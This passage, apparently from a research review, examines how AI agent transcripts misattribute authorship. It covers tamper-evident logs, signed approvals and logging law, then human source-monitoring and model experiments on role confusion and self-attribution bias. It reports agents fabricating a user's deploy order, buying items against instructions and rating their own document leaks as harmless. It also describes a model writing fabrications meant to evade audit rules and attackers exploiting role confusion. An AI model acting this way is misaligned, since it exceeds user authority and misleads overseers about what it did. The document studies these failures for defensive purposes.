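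The comparison caught all 28 of the falsified Aider runs. In the best-controlled test, the team set the rules before the records existed, then altered one item in each of 66 records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it flagged real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. On an earlier set of runs, model readers had only the harness's record, and the best of them noticed about half of the alterations.

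A low false-alarm rate depends on knowing how each harness behaves. In another test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the team had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sent a final tool result back to the model, which is harmless. After the team added more exceptions, the number of false alarms fell to one.

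The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would escape them. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence did. A one-line change to the rules then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also caused two false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness.

A harder case is when the harness gives the model the same false output that it writes in its record. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of the model's traffic contained the same false line, so it could not reveal the change. The process log revealed it in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, because it recorded the test program's exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded.

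Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it, which is a reason to keep a copy under someone else's control. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Their evidence is strong for short sessions, but no run lasted more than seven minutes, and people have reported invented user messages mainly in long sessions.

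### Recording what the user typed

The ledger has no entry where "please deploy" would appear. The check for fabrications excludes harness-written prompts because no outside recorder captured where they came from. One of the fabrications it missed was in a user prompt.

The log of the model's traffic could still help identify a message that the model invented, because the same words would appear in one of the model's replies and then in the next request under the user's label. But when the harness inserts the text, as Cursor's did with its notice about an interrupted response, none of the model's replies contain it, so only a record of what the person typed can show that they didn't type it.

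A full record therefore needs a recorder at each source. The application where the user types should log each message before the harness assigns it a role, and tools should log their results before the model sees them. With such a record, Dwyer could have settled who wrote the deploy order without asking Claude. Dai and colleagues tested recorders for the model and the computer, but not for the user's input.

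The agent must not be able to write to any of these logs. An agent that runs commands can usually change any file its user can, including a log on the same machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the log on a separate machine and gives the agent's software no keys. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity center at NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

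An independent record would settle some disputes about whether content is true, as well as who wrote it. If a model misquotes a file, an auditor can compare the quotation with the file's text in the log. But if the file was wrong, or the user told the model something untrue, an accurate log only shows where the error entered.

### Approvals signed at the source

For consequential actions, it may be better not to rely on the transcript for permission. A digital signature ties one exact message to the signer's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a publishing service required the user's signature on the exact version to publish, an invented "please deploy" would not get anything published, regardless of how it was labeled or what the model believed about it.

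*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary firm whose agent sends emails. The firm requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve it in advance, and a separate authorization server records it.

For one email, three records with different writers agree. The agent's log cites a grant, the server recorded a person's approval of it at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. For a second email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no grant. Zhao concludes that this email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete. This is consistent with a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, under which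 such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". For a third email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a grant existed.

The case is a teaching example, and Zhao did not run an agent. It shows that a signed approval can't prove the person understood what they were approving, and that it proves nothing if the agent has access to the signing key.

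Payments raise the same problem, with records split across several companies. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

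The article proposes that the provider convert each request into specific limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts, because the conversion could introduce an instruction the user never gave. The provider would sign the limits so that the retailer and payment service could check them before accepting an order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already records what each party to a purchase was shown, for use in disputes.

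### Signed reasoning

Model providers already sign one part of the transcript. Claude's reasoning reaches developers in encrypted blocks, and AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that a signature field lets the interface verify that Claude generated them. Anthropic also checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the interface returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed. Anthropic says it does this partly to prevent illicit distillation, the unauthorized use of Claude's output to train other models. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return Gemini's encrypted reasoning data exactly as received, and Gemini 3 returns an error if the data is missing when the model uses tools.

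These checks can establish who wrote a passage of reasoning without asking the model. They don't establish who wrote the user's messages or the tool results, which reach the model through the harness. If the harness mislabels a message from the start and sends it back with the same label each time, Anthropic's check won't detect the error.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't require them to be tamper-evident or written by an independent party.

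The European Union postponed the duty in July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of their role in products covered by EU safety law. Most coding agents will probably fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page explains that organizations using a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes a matching duty for companies that provide such systems. A harness's own log could meet these requirements and still contain every error that Dai and colleagues found.

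The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that the user had delegated that authority. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects different companies' records.

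### Cost and privacy

Computing fingerprints takes little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record a typical event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. They estimated that publishing one fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network, but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Companies that agree in advance on an outside party to hold the fingerprints don't need a blockchain.

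A second writer needs more storage because it has to keep the content as well as the fingerprints. Dai and colleagues' ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the version they built was 2.78 times as large as the records. Each record format also needed its own rules, although these took only 15 to 26 lines of code.

Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but would require proper records once an agent spends money, commits a business to something or advises a customer.

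Privacy is a harder problem, because a log that can settle any dispute must contain everything the user typed and every file the agent read. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content encrypted and separate from the chain, with a different key for each event. An investigator can then receive the keys to three events out of a thousand and read nothing else. They also leave the model's reasoning out of the log, partly for privacy, so their system couldn't settle a dispute about it.

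*aiAuthZ* handles deletion by erasing the encrypted content after a set period and keeping the fingerprints, so the chain still passes verification. Unless the logger mixed in secret or random data, a fingerprint might still reveal a short message, since anyone could compute the fingerprint of a guess such as "please deploy" and look for a match. For longer messages, erasure removes the evidence along with the private information. The log still proves that an entry existed, but nobody can recover its text unless someone has kept a copy.

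## Can source be judged from content? Evidence from people and models

Without an independent record, a reader has to infer where a passage came from using the passage and its surroundings. People infer the sources of their own memories in this way every day. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how they do it and why they are sometimes confidently wrong.

### Memories without labels

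Reality monitoring is the process by which people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they imagined or thought. People rely on it, for example, to decide whether they took their medication this morning or only thought about taking it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term in 1981. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) made it part of a broader framework that covers every judgment about where a memory came from, such as whether a story came from a newspaper or a friend.

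The framework's central claim is that a memory usually has no label showing its origin. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry with the same title, explain that people infer the origin from the memory's features. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, and details of time and place than memories of imagined events, which contain more traces of mental work, such as the effort of forming an image. A memory rich in perceptual detail therefore usually seems to be of a real event.

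These features differ only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so even a person who weighed every feature correctly would sometimes be wrong. An ideal auditor of a transcript faces the same kind of limit. People make more errors when the sources are similar, when they divide their attention, or when they have little time to answer.

People usually judge the source of a memory quickly and automatically, but they can also reason about it more slowly. A person might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that day. People tend to make this effort only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

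False memories can come from the inferences people ordinarily make to understand what they hear and see. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, people often remember hearing that he *broke* it. They infer the likely result and attribute it to the speaker. People who had waited briefly in an office later remembered seeing books, because offices usually contain them, but there were none. They also forgot a skull that was in the room. According to Johnson and Mitchell, accurate and inaccurate judgments arise from the same mechanisms, so a mistaken judgment need not feel different from an accurate one.

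### Whose idea was it?

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is mistaking someone else's idea for one's own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested it in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to add some that nobody had mentioned.

According to a summary quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students included at least one example that belonged to someone else when recalling their own, and 70% repeated an old example when trying to produce new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a rate of 3% to 9% of cases. The figures are compatible because small risks add up over many answers. A person who gives 16 answers, each with a 7% chance of being someone else's, has a 69% chance of at least one such error.

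Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required a full set of answers, so students may have made some of these errors knowingly, filling gaps with examples that weren't theirs. The design could also detect when people claimed others' ideas, but not when they credited their own ideas to others.

Hollins and colleagues therefore had people work in pairs, taking turns to name members of categories such as fruit and sports. Later, some tried to recall their own answers and others their partner's, with no pressure to guess. The lists of partners' answers contained about twice as many source errors as the lists of people's own answers. Both kinds of error increased with time. After a day, people credited their partner with 13.6% of the recalled ideas that were their own, and themselves with 9.0% of those that were their partner's.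 After a week, the figures were 27.3% and 24.3%.

When people falsely remembered an answer that neither they nor their partner had given, they tended to credit it to their partner. Psychologists call this the "it-had-to-be-you" effect. Claude made the same kind of error when it told Dwyer that the deploy message was his.

People also seem to rely on who was more likely to have spoken. In experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks that Hollins and colleagues review, people who had contributed a larger share of a group's ideas mistook more of other people's ideas for their own and credited fewer of their own to others. An ideal auditor deciding who wrote "please deploy" would also consider who was more likely to have written it.

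Working on an idea makes it much harder to remember whose it was. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four think of new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The participants then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas and pictured others. A week later, each participant claimed as their own an average of 0.26 ideas from other members that they had not worked on, 0.50 that they had pictured, and about 1.36 that they had improved. It made no difference whether they had improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's.

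Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea involves much the same mental work as having one, so traces of that work later lead people to misjudge the idea's source. In their earlier studies, the effect persisted even when people could earn money by avoiding plagiarism. People also plagiarize when their collaborator is a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, and plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

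### Invented answers and swapped photographs

In *Inventing Stories* (2008), Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza showed people a film, then questioned them about events that weren't in it and insisted on an answer. The participants resisted strongly, but ended up describing people, places and actions that they knew they were making up.

A week later, few of these inventions had become false memories. But eight weeks after the interview, when the participants described the film in their own words, they included their inventions nearly half the time. These included some that they had correctly and publicly rejected at the one-week test. On the source-monitoring account, they still remembered what they had said but had forgotten that an interviewer had pressed them into saying it.

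In a 2001 experiment by Zaragoza and colleagues, people were more likely to falsely remember a detail they had made up if the interviewer had told them their answer was correct. A user who thanks an agent for a fabricated test result gives a similar confirmation, which stays in the transcript.

People can also misjudge a choice they made a few seconds earlier. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph instead.

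Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they said afterwards they had suspected, the figure was no more than 26%. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. Independent raters found no difference in specificity, certainty or emotion between the explanations for real and swapped choices.

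This experiment is the closest human counterpart to rereading a transcript, because the participants were holding the photograph while they answered. They could detect the swap only by comparing the photograph with their memory of the face they had preferred, since nothing in the photograph itself revealed it. Usually they didn't detect it. Claude likewise invented a motive when asked about words that researchers had inserted into its response.

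### John Dean and the White House tapes

In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified to the Senate about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. He described dozens of conversations in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. At the time, senators had no way to check his account of what he and Nixon had said in private. A few weeks later, another witness revealed that Nixon had been secretly recording his conversations.

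In *John Dean's Memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of the tapes. Dean had vividly described a meeting on 15 September 1972 in which Nixon greeted him with praise for his work on the case. The transcript contained almost none of the remarks that Dean attributed to Nixon at that point. Dean was more accurate about a meeting in March 1973, particularly about his own remarks, which he had prepared in advance. He was also right about the most important fact, that Nixon knew of the cover-up and approved of it.

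Neisser found no sign that Dean was lying. Dean seems to have combined repeated experiences and his own hopes into single scenes that fit the general situation but got the details wrong. A careful reader could have checked his testimony for contradictions and still not known which sentences Nixon had spoken, because the accurate and inaccurate parts were equally detailed. The tapes could show which ones he had spoken because they didn't depend on Dean's memory.

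The tapes did depend on the White House, however. Somebody erased eighteen and a half minutes of conversation from one June 1972 tape, and nobody has recovered what was said.

### A word-pair test for models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human experiment for models. They gave a model one word, such as "thread", followed by either a second word to copy, such as "needle", or a blank to fill. The model then had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied by the task) or "internal" (made up by the model), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

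The researchers tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In the first experiment, the models answered the question about source immediately after each pair. In the second, they completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about source, and in half the sessions they received feedback on their answers.

| When the question came | Correct on words the model made up | Correct on words the task supplied |
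|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | From about chance to 100%, depending on the model |
| After all the pairs, without feedback | 38% | 76% |
| After all the pairs, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

In the first experiment, many errors on supplied words began with faulty copying. In one version of the task, the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, failed to reproduce the supplied word 63.2% of the time. If it wrote its own word instead, "internal" was arguably the right answer, but it counted as a mistake.

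In the second experiment, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the words supplied to them but only 38% of the words they had made up, calling the other 62% external. Much of this difference in accuracy comes from a general tendency to answer "external". Ranjan and colleagues instead interpret it as better memory for supplied words, and argue that it fits Johnson and Raye's theory, in which perceived items have richer features.

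Psychologists separate the ability to discriminate from such a tendency with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of made-up words called internal) − z(share of supplied words called internal)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that calls both kinds of word internal equally often has a d′ of 0, however often it does so. In the averages above, the models called 38% of their own words and 24% of the supplied words internal, which gives a d′ of about 0.4.

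One model probably accounted for most of that small ability. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near 0 when the researchers calculated it session by session. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 in the shorter sessions (a perfect score would have been about 2.8) and 1.62 in the longer ones. By contrast, one version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 sessions.

If the model could still read the conversation, it could have answered every question correctly by checking whether the user's message contained the second word or a blank. A role label alone would not have been enough, because the model wrote the second word in its own turn each time, whether it was copying or inventing it.

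Some models may not have had access to the early pairs. Ranjan and colleagues left the context size at the default of Ollama, the program that ran the models, and if the sessions exceeded that size, the early pairs may have dropped out. Two results suggest that this was not the main cause. Llama 3.3 did well under the same conditions, and doubling the number of pairs barely changed accuracy when there was no feedback. Only a repeat with a larger context could rule it out.

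The words themselves also gave a weak clue to their source. The models rated pairs they had completed as more closely related than supplied pairs, by an average of 12.8 points out of 100, probably because a model fills the blank with the association it finds strongest. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a judge who knew only the rating could identify the source about 62% of the time. Most of the models did no better than chance after the delay, so they didn't use even this clue well.

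The models' confidence did not indicate which answers were right. After the delay, their average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between correct and incorrect answers. With feedback in the shorter sessions, Llama 3.3 became better at identifying the source, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Feedback led Gemma 3 12B to reverse its answers, more often than not calling its own words external and supplied words internal.

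People who had done a similar task with the same word lists also tended to call imagined words external, but this doesn't show that the models' tendency has the same cause. The experiment is limited to single words and to six models that were well behind the leading ones by late 2026. Still, it shows that a model can correctly identify what it has just written but fail to do so a few turns later.

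### Text that sounds like reasoning

Edelman and colleagues found that models judge speakers partly by style, which raises the question of how much weight the role label has inside a model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this with role probes, simple classifiers that detect information about roles in a model's internal states.

Such a probe is hard to build because role and style normally go together. Users ask questions, for example, while a model's reasoning is full of phrases like "The user wants". A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to recognize the style and ignore the label. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues placed each passage of ordinary web text, unchanged, under five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained the probe to predict the role from the model's internal states. Because the text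 was the same under every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the labels.

They then tested the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe gave each token a probability of being the model's own reasoning:

| Labels in the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning-style text is reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
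| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labeled as the user's | 85% |

With the correct labels, the user's text scored only 3% and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe worked as intended. But the model's reasoning scored just as high when its label was missing or wrong as when it was correct. When the whole conversation was labeled as the user's, the probe gave the reasoning-style text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They interpret it to mean that the model represents "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style prevails when the two conflict.

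These three figures come from one conversation with one model, but a broader test gave similar results. The researchers relabeled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from a user and at most a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

In another test, they had a model rephrase imitation reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The imitation's average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. Before the rephrasing, it had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. An exaggerated version of a style can evidently seem more authentic to a model than real examples of that style.

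A statement in the text about who is speaking can also change a passage's apparent role, as can the passage's position. The further a passage was from the beginning of the context, the less it registered as a system instruction, and adding system labels did not change this.

Attackers can exploit role confusion by making planted text look as if it came from a trusted role. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a related signal of successful attacks in two newer models.

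We can't infer from a probe reading what a model would answer if asked who wrote a passage. The correct label might still affect the model's states in ways this probe doesn't detect, and a model might use that information when a question requires it. Ye and colleagues also tested only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. But their results make it less likely that a model will use the label by default.

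Relying on style works well in most conversations, because style and label usually agree. When they disagree, style can reveal the true author, as it would if a harness mistakenly stored a model's reasoning as a user message. But style would be misleading if a model invented a user message such as "Please deploy" and the harness correctly stored it in the model's own turn, because the words would still sound like a user's.

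### Why rereading is not enough

A person who could replay the past word for word would not need source monitoring. With such a record, Brown and Murphy's students could have looked up who had named each example. A model is much closer to that position because it can read its context exactly as written, but it can still make source errors for several reasons.

The simplest is that the text it rereads may already be false or mislabeled and, like the swapped photographs, still look perfectly good.

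Even when the transcript contains the answer, the model still has to use it. A transformer produces each word by combining information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on what it learned in training. It doesn't automatically search for the line that would settle a question, as an ordinary program could. In the word-pair test, the decisive evidence was a blank in an earlier message, but most of the models apparently answered from a general tendency instead. Someone who makes a quick judgment without stopping to recall that Frank was out of town does much the same thing.

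Sun and colleagues' results suggest that asking the model to quote the original message might prompt the slower kind of judgment, though Ranjan and colleagues did not test this. Even a quotation needs checking, because models sometimes miscopy. In the word-pair test, corrective feedback almost quadrupled the odds that a model would fail to reproduce a supplied word.

A third reason is that the model may find the right passage but still misidentify who wrote it, because it gives more weight to the style than to the label. Rereading might not help, since the style would be the same each time.

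The comparison with people is limited because models are given source labels. According to the source-monitoring framework, people have to infer the origin of a memory because it has no label. A transcript labels every message, and most of the labels are right. When the labels are accurate, a program that only read them would outperform the people in all of these experiments. Ye and colleagues found a weakness in models that human memory doesn't have, in which other clues override a usable label.

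Time also affects people and models differently. In Hollins and colleagues' experiment, people made at least about twice as many attribution errors after a week as after a day. The text in a model's context stays the same however often the model rereads it, but the model's access to that text can get worse as other text accumulates, and the model loses it altogether if the harness removes it.

People and models may differ most in the evidence they have for telling the real from the invented. People can often rely on perceptual detail because seeing something leaves a different kind of memory from imagining it. A model receives both a real tool result and its own invention as tokens, and the invention need not be vaguer. For example, a model can make up a test report with file names, line numbers and a running time of 0.42 seconds, all in the real program's format. Someone who judged the report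 by its detail, as people do with their memories, would accept it.

Traces of mental work help people recognize what they imagined. The transcript may still contain something similar in the steps around a claim, such as a command the model issued, a result the harness returned, or reasoning in which the model wrote that it would assume a value. These steps are often better evidence of the claim's source than its style is.

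## Do models judge text differently when it is their own?

A model can let an error pass because it is in the model's own turn, even with clear evidence of the error in its context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this leniency in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### The same patch in three places

Their main experiments used patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench problem and rated its correctness in three formats. In the first, it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In the second, it wrote the patch in one reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new session, with no indication of who had written it. The patch was the same each time, so its quality cannot explain differences in the ratings.

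The researchers ran the software's own tests to learn which patches worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. For patches by GPT-5, the results were:

| Where GPT-5 saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
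|---|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new session | 0.99 | 1 |
| In its previous reply | 0.92 | 8 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

GPT-5 became more generous mainly toward its failing patches. Its ratings of working patches rose less, so the two groups moved closer together.

Khullar and colleagues also planted code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and recommended insecure practices. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed this advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. Part of that increase may instead come from the misleading comments, which a model can still read when it reviews its patch in the same conversation.

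The largest shifts occurred in a simulated company where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 when the leak was its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. When the patch was in a user's message, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 between prompts that named the model as the author, named another model, or named nobody. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch.

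Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. But Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 named a planted error in every trial, even when the error was in its own thoughts, though they ran only 57 such trials. Reasoning may also help more with a wrong step that a model can recompute than with a risk rating, which leaves more room for leniency.

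### Why tests on fixed examples flatter self-review

Developers often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote, which can miss self-attribution bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches were in Claude's own turn. Comparing this result with GPT-5's ratings of its own patches doesn't isolate the bias, because both the rater and its relation to the author change. But Khullar and colleagues also tested many pairs of models, and ratings rose most when the same model wrote and reviewed the patch.

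Suppose a model gives failing patches in a fixed test set about 4 out of 10, so a developer blocks anything it scores below 6. If the model then rates its own failing patches three points higher, a typical one scores 7 and gets through. By relying on the test set, the developer has misjudged both how good the reviewer is and where to set the threshold.

A fixed test can even suggest the opposite bias. In one experiment with essays the models had not written, seven of the ten models judged an essay more harshly when the prompt presented it as their own. The shifts ranged from 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B to 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, models did underrate the risk of some computer actions that somebody else had scripted and placed in their turn.

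Style alone cannot explain the bias, because the model also sees its own patch in the baseline. The bias seems to appear only when the text is in the model's turn and resembles the model's own writing. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own answers "in some way".

A model may not be able to report this recognition. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written various summaries, answers and programs. Models were less accurate when the text appeared in an assistant's turn than when it appeared in a user's message. When models judged a single text in an assistant's turn and the possible authors were equally capable, all 12 models compared had an estimated accuracy within five percentage points of guessing. Models may therefore be most lenient toward their own text when it appears in an assistant's turn,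 where they are also worst at identifying it.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks. They did not test sessions with many turns or ones where compaction had replaced part of the transcript, so the size of the bias in a long coding session is unknown.

### Preferring one's own answer

An older finding, called self-preference, is that models comparing answers tend to favor their own. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as the cause. They found that models give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, as their own text usually is.

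In such comparisons, the texts differ. A model that prefers its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates these possibilities by holding the answer fixed:

bias = the model's score for its own answer − the average score that other judges give the same answer

Some judges are also stricter than others. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations, then subtracted each judge's general leniency and each assistant's general quality. Every model still favored itself, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model favored itself most, by 12.9 points.

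*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) seems to contradict this. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own explanations of business risk harshly, with bias scores of −0.33 and −0.31, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored theirs generously, at +0.77 and +0.71. Removing the authors' names reduced these biases but reversed none of them. But Claude also marked GPT-5.1 down by 0.33, which suggests general strictness more than self-criticism.

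St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim the text they think is better. When models chose between two texts, how often they picked their own as "mine" was closely related to how often they picked it as "better". Training three models to recognize their own text also made them prefer it more often. A developer who trained a model this way to improve its audits of authorship might make it a less impartial judge of quality.

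Self-preference matters less than self-attribution bias in most self-audits, because a user who asks "Did you make that up?" rarely supplies another text for comparison.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

A model's own mistakes earlier in the context can also make it more likely to make new ones, a tendency called self-conditioning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* using a deliberately easy task. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total.

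Mistakes accumulate on long tasks even if the chance of making one never changes. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, the number of steps H that it completes without error with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues found that the chance of a mistake rose as the task went on. Either the longer context or the mistakes in it could have caused this.

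To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong. For example, if the history gave a wrong total of 60 and the next word was worth −64, −4 counted as right.

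Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, so size had largely solved the problem of length. Errors in the history still reduced their accuracy, an effect called self-conditioning.

Reasoning mode worked better for Qwen3 models, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to work step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

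Sinha and colleagues tried three other fixes:

- Asking the model to check its total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.
- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this suits only tasks that don't depend on older turns.

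They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such tasks was a mistake.

The planted answers in the addition task were in the model's turn, but the model had not written them. The experiment therefore shows what errors under the model's label do, and it doesn't compare them with errors under anyone else's. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, made that comparison with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

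| Average effect | Error or opposing view in the model's earlier turns | Same in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, coding | 36% | 45% |
| Fall in accuracy, spatial reasoning | 37% | 39% |
| Answers reversed, controversial claims | 28% | 18% |

On problems with a right answer, a user's error did at least as much harm as errors that appeared to be the model's own, even though the coding test repeated the model's error over five turns and included the user's error only once. But on matters of opinion, the models deferred more to what they appeared to have said themselves.

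*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing a small coding model its own failed program lowered its score by 6.1 percentage points compared with simply trying again, while showing it solved examples from other tasks did not lower its score. The paper attributes the harm to self-conditioning. But the solved examples came from the model's own past successes, so the relevant difference was seeing a failed attempt at the same problem rather than seeing its own work. The harm disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

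Later work also qualifies the finding that reasoning solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect solutions to hard problems, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each solution before solving the problem from scratch. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%, and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b's from 51.9% to 18.8%. Open models still lost accuracy when told that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, their new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers they had produced without seeing it.

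An audit that correctly identifies an error may therefore not undo its influence, because the error remains in the context while the model writes the correction. Nam and colleagues found that training small models on conversations with planted errors made them much more accurate when such errors appeared in the context, but did not reliably improve their ability to correct themselves over several attempts.

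### When trusting earlier turns makes sense

One reasonable explanation for some of this behavior is that most of a typical transcript is accurate, and an agent that doubted every earlier step would make little progress. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the value of trusting the transcript with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They paused an agent just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change had really taken effect and whether the tool's message reported success or failure.

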